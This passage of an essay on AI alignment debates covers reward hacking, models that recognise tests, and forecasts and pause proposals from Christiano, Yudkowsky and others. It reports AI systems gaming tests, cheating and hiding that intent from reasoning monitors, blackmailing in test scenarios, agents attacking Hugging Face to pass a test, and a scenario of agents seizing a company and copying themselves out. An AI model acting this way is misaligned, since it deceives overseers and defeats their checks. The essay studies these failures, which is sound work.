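The results count against the idea that training can only teach a model to perform well on cases like those it has seen. But Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating, which is how models developed bad motives in both of Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments. The researchers tested mostly small and medium-sized models, and do not fully understand why the methods work.

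Other attempts have gone less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs, rather than badly behaved ones, made little difference in realistic tests of conversation and agent work. Documents about misaligned AI did make the model worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. OpenAI used different documents, models and tests from Anthropic's, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that success depends on details nobody has identified. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

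### Models that recognise a test

Nearly all the evidence that a model has good motives comes from tests, and newer models are better at noticing when they are taking one. Let m be how often a model misbehaves when it believes a situation is real, and q the share of tests that it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, then

misbehaviour observed = (1 − q) × m

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of audit tests and its successor in 1 percent, and both behave well whenever they recognise a test. If both recognise half of the tests, the true rate of misbehaviour has fallen from 4 percent to 2. But the scores would be the same if the first model recognised half of the tests and the successor three-quarters, in which case the true rate would still be 4 percent and the successor would only have become better at spotting tests.

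Developers can look for signs in a model's writing that it suspects it is being tested, or make their tests more realistic. In January 2026 Anthropic revised Petri, its automated auditing tool, partly for this purpose. Leike had judged that such suspicion explained only a small part of his company's progress up to then. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that doesn't need to write down its reasoning can also notice a test without mentioning it.

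Training against a test can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero partly because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios much like the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Vaid recounts a similar result at OpenAI, where researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor found acceptable. Under strong training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it meant to. This is a problem for Christiano's remedies because both checking and adversarial training give developers faults to train away, and that training may remove only the signs of a fault.

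Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and misbehaved in order to pass it. In the blackmail scenarios, Claude seems to have treated the situation as the opening of a story and played the part of a fictional AI. Bad behaviour in an obviously artificial test is therefore also weaker evidence than it looks, though it is still worrying that a model attacked a real company to do well in a test.

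Hubinger places some hope in examining models' internals. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly in a test, but it isn't obvious that it can better avoid thinking about the fact that it is acting. He also wants researchers to deliberately build models with known faults and test which methods detect those faults. The model Anthropic trained in its 80 hackable environments was one of these, and ordinary audits found little sign that anything was wrong with it.

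### How the predictions have fared

MIRI was right that good behaviour in training can be a poor guide to what a model will do elsewhere. Good behaviour failed to carry over when models trained on conversations were used as agents, and the same problem occurred on a large scale at OpenAI. But the motives researchers have found so far are recognisable to people and less alien than MIRI expected. Models try to satisfy a grader, help other agents or imitate fictional characters. MIRI's account also gave no reason to expect that training a model on a few million words of good advice to other people would improve its own behaviour. Yudkowsky could reply that today's models are still too weak to test his claims about superintelligence, and that a cleverer system would hide its motives.

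His boldest claim is that even a faultless reward would produce the wrong goal. This remains untested in large models because nobody has a faultless reward to train them on, but experiments in CoinRun show that it can happen in a small model.

Christiano's general worry has held up well. Agents pursue reward in ways that harm people, and a few have tampered with the evidence. He also said in 2022 that researchers could produce deception in the laboratory and study it before it became dangerous, and Anthropic has done this. His hope for checking and adversarial training has held up less well. Both are useful, but neither prevented the incidents of 2026, and he no longer writes as if they would be enough.

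People who favoured the laboratory approach predicted that developers could find faults and train them away. They were right about blackmail, and Kutasov and colleagues showed that a good fix can work well beyond the cases that prompted it. But the approach depends on somebody noticing a fault before it does serious damage. After Claude models attacked real systems in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

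## Whether there will be time to correct mistakes

Anthropic could add new tests after its models attacked real systems because the attacks did limited harm and people found out about them. Learning from failures requires failures of that kind. Yudkowsky's best-known argument against relying on such failures is that a powerful enough AI will fail only once.

### The first critical attempt

If an AI is too weak to do irreparable damage, its developers can get alignment wrong, see what happened and try again, but they can't do that with an AI that is able to kill everybody. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls the first run of such a system the "first critical try". The developers' methods will have to work on that try, although they can have practised only on less dangerous systems.

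The more powerful system will also have options that the weaker ones lacked. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of an AI that could replace people with puppets who keep telling it how helpful it is. Its developers could not have rewarded it for leaving people alone, because it never had this choice in training.

How much practice developers get depends on how quickly AI passes through human level. MIRI expects this to happen fast, as it did in Go, where programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within about a year. Language models have improved more slowly and unevenly, overtaking people at different tasks in different years, so researchers have had time to study models that were very good at some tasks and poor at others.

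Christiano accepts that some failures would be permanent, but argues that people can learn a great deal from systems not quite capable of causing them, because those systems will be similar to the ones that are. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, which draws on arguments by Christiano and others, extends this into a chain in which people align an AI about as capable as themselves, that AI aligns a slightly more capable successor, and so on, so that no system has to align one vastly cleverer than itself.

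According to the essay, the effort available for checking grows along with the ability of the systems that need checking. This is its response to the possible objection that the many small steps hide one enormous leap. Suppose developers have agents they can trust with research tasks that would take a person a year, and want an agent for two-year tasks. Several of the one-year agents could work together to mark the new agent's work. Or they could collect hard forecasting questions from history and withhold the answers, which would let them mark forecasts they could not have made themselves.

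Yudkowsky and Soares had already objected that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment. The essay replies that agents capable of year-long research tasks might be enough to start the chain. A commenter was unconvinced because Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. Developers can check whether a model has altered a test, but they would find it much harder to check whether a change to its successor makes that successor more obedient or just better at avoiding detection.

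The same commenter objected to the essay's claim that things could go either way, arguing that uncertainty can just mean that a person has not yet seen the decisive argument. Someone asked for the last digit of 139! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 139) might give each digit a 10 percent chance, but the last digit has to be 0 because one of the numbers is 10. The point about uncertainty is true, but it helps Yudkowsky only if his argument is decisive, and people who have studied it for years still disagree about that.

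Chains of small steps are a good answer to the claim that there must be one giant leap, but they work only if developers have time to examine each new system before it builds the next. A 2025 essay on Anthropic's alignment blog expected developers to "muddle through" without a deep understanding of AI, partly because gaining one might take many years and competition would not let them wait that long. The essay's plan depends on developers being able to detect dangerous misalignment in early general AI.

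### Christiano and Alfour

In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, Christiano discussed these questions online with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour thought that companies were racing each other, that alignment was hard in ways people are bad at dealing with, and that there was little time to get better at it.

He doubted that researchers would get useful feedback, because alignment and intelligence are abstract ideas, and people are bad at breaking such ideas into smaller parts, or agreeing about them, without plenty of measurements. He compared the problem to psychology, sociology and philosophy. But Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory before it became dangerous, and measure whether a remedy was working in a way that ought to carry over to an attempted coup by AI. If deceptive models turned out to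 be a problem, he thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study them in the same way.

Alfour expected methods that worked in the laboratory to fail outside it. For example, an AI with access to the internet could keep notes there, and tools for reading the network's weights would miss whatever it stored there. Christiano replied that researchers could test for this in models that were not yet dangerous. He asked whether Alfour expected AI to gain this ability at about the same time as the ability to cause a catastrophe. Alfour did, because he expected the first ability to lead to the second.

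Christiano also expected companies to put 5 to 50 percent of all investment in AI into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1 to 5 percent. Alfour added that outsiders would struggle to tell spending on alignment from spending on public relations after a small accident. Christiano expected concern about the risks to delay AI by three to six months if they looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his typical scenario where things were heading for disaster. Alfour agreed with those estimates, though he doubted that people would use the time and money well.

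Christiano expected the delay to come from frightening evidence. He described an experiment in which a model cheats and an overseer corrects it, slightly more capable models behave well, and then a still more capable one disables the overseer, with no failed attempts in between. He thought a result like this would persuade the leading companies. Alfour thought laboratory results would not persuade anyone, and that an AI would not misbehave in the real world until it was strong enough to win.

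Four years later, each of them looks right about something. Alfour was wrong to expect AI to wait, since agents attacked Hugging Face in the real world, and clumsily enough for people to catch them. Christiano was right that researchers would be able to produce and study such behaviour. But the evidence has caused much less delay than either predicted.

In the clearest case, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued during it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gave the response of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous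 capabilities by two or three days. That is much less than three months, though longer delays may still come and Christiano's estimates covered the whole period before a disaster.

In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of its computing power to aligning superintelligence, which was well within Christiano's range for spending. The team that was supposed to use it lasted less than a year, which is closer to what Alfour feared.

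### How Christiano's forecasts changed

Christiano has given several estimates since then, and they are easy to misread because they concern different events.

| Year and month | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI able to build a Dyson sphere by 2030 | 15% |
| 2023 | The same by 2040 | 40% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control of AI within one year | 4% |
| September 2026 | The same within three years | 15% |
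| November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year, without a slowdown | about 1 in 3 |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | nearer 10% than 1% |

A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure that would capture most of a star's energy. Christiano took the phrase to mean having about a billion times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In an earlier interview with Patel, he said the 2023 figures were six to nine months old and largely made up, and that his other guesses in the same conversation implied about 60 percent by 2040.

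He had two main reasons for not giving a higher estimate. Researchers could predict that larger models would be cleverer, but had no good way to predict how large a model would have to be to do a person's job. And even a very clever model might need a lot of extra data and engineering before companies could use it in most jobs. He also thought things generally took longer than people expected, especially over three or four years.

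Still, Christiano's 2023 forecast allowed for rapid progress. He said that a Dyson sphere by 2030 would probably require AI that could do human jobs within three or four years, so he was giving at least a 15 percent chance to such AI by about 2027. He now gives a one-in-three chance that AI will be far better than people at almost everything by about the same date.

His September 2026 statement on joining the OpenAI Foundation's board explains the change. AI is doing a growing share of the research that produces better AI. If AI could do all of that research, each improvement would provide more and better researchers to work on the next. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to automate its research fully within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He wrote that the six months after full automation could bring more progress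 in algorithms than the nine years since the transformer. He expected the result to be superintelligence, and wrote that without more robust alignment people would permanently lose control of it, in which case "most people could die".

The figures from that statement allow for the possibility that developers slow down. They also imply that he expected the danger to grow, since a steady 4 percent a year would give

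1 − 0.96³ ≈ 0.12

over three years, and he said 15 percent.

The November figure may not be much of an increase. Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and 4 percent is already closer to 10 than to 1 if one compares ratios. But he also said that the risk would be significantly more than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. His tone had changed too. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which Christiano said the top priority was to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government was three, six or twelve months away. Mowshowitz observed that the world Christiano described was remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, except for the timing.

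Others revised their forecasts in the same month, many after METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggested early 2028 as the median date for superintelligence if nobody slows down. In a debate summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 percent. Ege Erdil put it at about 20 percent, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

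Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought AI was somewhat less likely than not to be able to take over AI research in 2027, and worried that some people were overreacting. He wanted plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrived in 2027. That seems the right way to plan when forecasts differ this much.

### How many repairs fit

The speed of progress matters to the laboratory approach because a repair takes time. Somebody has to notice the fault, work out its cause, try a remedy and check the result. Suppose that at today's pace, developers would have W months between the first model that shows a certain fault and the first model in which that fault would be disastrous. If one repair takes c months, they can make W/c attempts. If AI makes progress s times faster and repairs r times faster, the number becomes

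n = (W / c) × (r / s)

Take W = 24 months and c = 3 months, which allows eight attempts. Christiano's scenario has at least nine years' progress in algorithms happening in six months, so s is about 18. If repairs take as long as they do now, developers get

8 × 1/18 ≈ 0.4

attempts, which means that the dangerous model arrives before they have finished their first repair. They get their eight attempts back only if repairs also become 18 times faster.

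The laboratories' plan to have AI do alignment research requires both good research and AI that speeds up repairs about as much as it speeds up everything else. That speedup may happen for faults that an automated test can find in an hour. It looks less likely for faults that appear only after a model has worked for days, and less likely still for repairs that need a decision from a board of directors or a government.

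The calculation assumes that progress is smooth and every fault is visible, and Yudkowsky would dispute both assumptions. But it shows that someone can reject most of his argument and still reach a similar conclusion. If progress is fast enough, developers may get only one attempt even when they have learned what they needed to know from weaker systems.

### The case for pausing algorithmic progress

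Christiano now argues that developers should pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets. As Patel summarises the argument, China could otherwise steal superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. A company might then see its models going wrong and want to stop, but be unable to because somebody else would have the same models and carry on.

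This makes security a condition for correcting mistakes. A company can work on a serious fault for six months only if it keeps its lead during that time. Christiano told Patel that slowing down midway through the process would be costly and painful, and that risk assessment at the companies was probably not mature enough for them to notice when things were starting to go wrong. Pausing earlier avoids some of these problems, since the models a thief could steal would be less dangerous. Progress in algorithms is a natural thing to pause because better algorithms immediately improve the AI doing the research.

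Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes the disaster Christiano has in mind as a much larger version of the attack on Hugging Face. In Christiano's scenario, a group of agents inside a company gains control of the company, copies itself out and takes over the computers that everyone depends on. Security against foreign thieves would not be enough to prevent this, though some of the same precautions would help.

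The proposal is narrower than a general halt because it would let developers keep working on security and alignment, and it has a condition for ending. It is hard to enforce. An inspector can count chips, but an algorithmic improvement may be a few lines of code or an idea in somebody's head, so the companies would have to trust each other not to look for one.

Christiano's doubts about current methods make the pause more urgent. According to Patel, he thinks that fixing faults in rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. In Häggström's account, Christiano expects things to end badly unless AI comes up with something clever that people have not thought of.

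Mowshowitz's summary gives a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. This is starker than the figures Christiano gave for the coming year, but the two are compatible. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year, followed by a one-in-two chance of losing control of it, comes to

1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 17 percent

which fits his "significantly more than a 10% risk" at full speed. The calculation is only a rough check, because people would use several approaches together and those might do better than any one of them.

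### What he has conceded

Christiano's answer to *AGI Ruin* relied on AI improving in small, gradual steps. He now thinks it quite possible that the decisive part of that improvement will take only months, which brings him closer to Yudkowsky's view. Each model may still be only a little better than the last, but that helps little if new models arrive too quickly for anyone to examine them.

He has also conceded that nobody has the dependable procedure he sought in 2016, and that developers may have to stop as a result. In September he wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries. MIRI had reached a similar conclusion several years earlier.

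His estimates remain far from MIRI's. He gives a 15 percent chance of losing control within three years, while MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene. The figures are not directly comparable, since his covers a fixed period and allows for precautions, but a 50 percent chance of controlling superintelligence with one current approach would still be far more hopeful than anything MIRI has said. He also has not accepted that practice on weaker systems is uninformative, and he still expects fixes on current models to help with the next few generations. He thinks developers can do a great deal on their own by slowing down where necessary, publishing evidence about risk and agreeing on common standards.

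The pause Christiano wants would allow time for the kind of work he has always recommended. MIRI wants a halt that might last for generations, because it does not think such work would succeed in any period a company would consider. Someone who accepts Christiano's forecast can support his pause without sharing MIRI's pessimism about such work.

### Whether hands-on alignment work helps

If there may be only a year or two to correct mistakes, people who work on alignment have to ask whether their work adds to that time or uses it up. In the autumn of 2026 they argued at length about whether prosaic alignment, in its broader sense, does any good.

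*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) sets out both positions. Opponents say the methods are unlikely to work on superintelligence. They argue that because a company can't sell a model that misbehaves, fixing the model helps the company release it sooner, and the world gets more powerful AI without getting safer. They also say that fixing the visible faults makes a frightening incident less likely, when such an incident might persuade people to stop. Supporters say that researchers are learning a lot about alignment, some of which may apply to superintelligence. At the least, they say, the work should let people safely use models a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could, and those models can then help solve the problem.

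Both complaints resemble the ones that people made in 2023 about RLHF, but there is now much less time for the benefits to arrive.

Halberstadt is a useful defender of the work because he accepts its opponents' first premise. He points out that theorists have spent years on alignment and, as far as he can see, are not close to solving it, whereas AI has already solved theoretical problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. He strongly favours a pause, but thinks that without one, people will survive only if a descendant of today's models solves alignment for them. The purpose of prosaic work is to reach that model without a disaster, and to have good enough reasons to trust its answer while still checking it.

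The comparison with mathematics is weak in one respect, which is that a computer can check a proof, so nobody had to trust the AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis. A proposed solution to alignment would include claims about how a system will behave in situations nobody has seen. Halberstadt partly recognises this, since he wants theorists to turn alignment into concrete mathematical questions. His comparison holds to the extent that they can. For the parts of alignment they can't turn into mathematics, people would be relying on the AI's judgement and motives.

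Halberstadt calls it naive to think that companies would slow down if they could not align their models. He argues that they have too much money at stake and would instead find tricks that appear to work but fail disastrously in unfamiliar situations. Ashe Vazquez Nuñez asked whether he would change his mind if prosaic alignment already fit this description. Halberstadt replied that his argument would fail if no method were better than any other, but that some plainly are. He would support the work even if it only took models from 90 to 99 percent safe, and he considers looking for flaws in existing methods and monitoring models in use to be part of it.

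That answer is reasonable for a model that people can correct, but weaker for one that acts millions of times a day, since a 1 percent chance of serious misbehaviour per action would mean tens of thousands of incidents daily.

### Staying inside or walking out

Much of the argument was about whether people should work for the leading companies. In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander distinguished two plans. Under Plan A, the world agrees to pause AI, preferably for decades. Under Plan C, the world fails to agree, so the most safety-minded companies build a lead over the others, stop just before superintelligence, and use that time for alignment research with the help of very advanced AI. They wait to release their own superintelligence until just before a less careful rival would release one.

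Alexander supports Plan A but wants good alignment teams inside the companies in case it fails. He objected to what he called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that worried companies must stop at once and worried employees must resign, whatever everyone else does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answered that anyone helping to build something that might kill everybody needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thought that people who resign and raise the alarm have an effect. But he found that the two sides differed less in practice than they seemed to.

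Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was harsher. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) he compared Plan C with the openly nationalistic case for winning the race. Plan C is thoughtful in tone while the nationalistic case is domineering, but in his view, under both, the people who consider themselves the good side should build dangerous AI as fast as they can.

Plan C differs from simple racing only if the leading company actually stops and uses up its lead. Christiano's worry about theft is a serious problem for the plan, because a company whose models have been stolen no longer has a lead. He also disagrees with Alexander about when to pause. Alexander wants to wait until the last moment, when researchers would have the most advanced AI to study and to help them. Christiano wants at least one pause now, because waiting makes each theft or mistake more harmful.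 Christiano has the stronger argument until security improves.

Halberstadt opposes boycotting alignment jobs because the companies offering them have plenty of talented applicants. He argues that somebody else will take the job, and that person will not care about human extinction. He advises people to state publicly, before they start, what would make them resign.

A commenter pointed out that this could equally be a reason to stay away. If the replacement would do the job just as well, the worried researcher is free to do something that only a worried person would do, such as working for METR. In the commenter's experience, the companies did not find it easy to fill these jobs with good people. Halberstadt answered that the replacement would be just as talented but would work on releasing the current model rather than on methods that might last. He agreed that anyone with a better safety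 job elsewhere should keep it.

He also admitted that the same reasoning might justify taking a job making AI more capable, which he thinks is wrong, and that he had no clear answer. People can excuse almost anything by saying that somebody else would do it, so the argument depends on what a worried employee would do differently.

Seth Herd and a writer called cousin_it considered the broader question of how people who want to reduce the risk should divide their money and effort between alignment and slowing AI down. For *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), they exchanged statements in private and revised them until neither wanted further changes. They convinced each other on many points and ended up much closer together, which had not happened in their previous debate. In a comment on Halberstadt's essay the next day, Herd wrote that he thought people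 should do both, because alignment work and a slowdown would each help in different possible futures. He had not seen anyone weigh the benefits and harms at length and conclude that independent alignment research should stop.

### Weighing the two effects

Herd's point can be made more exact. Let s be the chance that the world slows AI down for long enough, g the chance of a good outcome if it does, and a the chance of a good outcome if it doesn't. The overall chance of a good outcome is

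s × g + (1 − s) × a

Suppose alignment work raises a by Δa but lowers s by Δs, because it hides warnings. As long as both changes are small, the work does more good than harm if

(1 − s) × Δa > (g − a) × Δs

If the chance of a slowdown is 20% (s = 0.2) and the chance of a good outcome with one is 90% (g = 0.9), someone who puts the chance of a good outcome without a slowdown at 50% (a = 0.5) should accept a loss of up to four percentage points in s for a two-point gain in a. Someone who puts a at only 0.1 should accept a loss of at most two points for the same gain, and probably expects a much smaller gain. If the work raises a by only 0.2 points, a 0.2-point fall in the chance of a slowdown cancels the benefit.

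These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the possibility that the work also makes powerful AI arrive sooner. But it explains why people who agree about most of the facts reach opposite conclusions. Opposing prosaic work makes the most sense for someone who thinks that the work hardly helps and that a slowdown is achievable but easily lost.

The opponents' two complaints, that alignment work speeds up release and that it hides warnings, also partly conflict. If companies can't release a model until it is aligned, alignment work speeds up release, but the flawed models would have stayed inside the company and frightened few people. If companies release flawed models anyway, alignment work does hide warnings, but release doesn't depend on it. Alignment work can have both effects for different faults, though probably not at full strength for the same one.

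Alignment work has sometimes determined when people could use a model. When one of its models kept getting round restrictions, OpenAI restored its staff's access only after researchers had repaired it. But the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.

The argument about warnings also holds only if a bad enough incident would lead to a slowdown. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, public and easy to understand, but it did not lead to one. Jurkovic thinks that lobbying the US federal government for a pause would be promising only after an incident about ten times as severe. Letting models stay dangerous in the hope of such an incident is very risky, since nobody can control how severe it would be. An incident also works as a warning only if people draw the right conclusion from it, and they may decide that it was a minor fault the company has already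 fixed.

The effect on warnings also depends on the kind of alignment work. Training a model on scenarios close to its tests can remove the signs of a fault without fixing the fault. Building deliberately misaligned models, investigating incidents and attacking other people's safeguards all produce warnings without waiting for an accident. The opponents have a good case against that kind of training, but almost none against the other work.

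On balance the supporters have the stronger argument, mainly because companies seem likely to go ahead with or without good alignment work. Their argument would be much weaker if governments were close to agreeing on a pause, but they do not appear to be. Amodei wrote that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland's group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate with China, because it thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Even Jurkovic, who wants most people to spend the next 6 to 12 months trying to bring about a pause or a sharp slowdown, would keep some people working on alignment in case that effort fails.

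### Evidence that would decide it

Company records could show whether alignment work speeds up release. For each major model, an outside investigator would need to know when it was otherwise ready, which faults the company found, and how long the company delayed release to fix them. If companies often held models back until the alignment team had finished, the opponents would be right that the team's work speeds up release. If companies released models on schedule whatever the team reported, Halberstadt would be right that withholding the work would not slow them down.

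Researchers could also measure how long their methods keep working. They could take a method that worked on one generation of models and apply it unchanged to the next two or three, using tests that weren't used to develop it. If the benefit held steady, they would have some reason to trust the method for another generation or two, which is all Halberstadt asks of it. If the benefit shrank each time, the work would mostly be helping to sell the current model.

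The effect of warnings is harder to test because serious incidents are few and all different. But people can record what companies and governments did in the months after each one, and whether anyone changed a release date, a budget or a law because of it. If a second incident on the scale of the Hugging Face incident had as little effect, it would seriously weaken the case for leaving faults visible.

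The most urgent measurement is how quickly developers fix faults compared with how quickly they produce stronger models. Developers could publish the dates on which they first saw each fault, understood it and confirmed a fix, and outsiders could compare these with the pace of new models. If the time needed for fixes falls as fast as the time between models, iteration may still work if research accelerates. If it doesn't, Christiano's argument for pausing applies even to people who are confident that every fault can be fixed.
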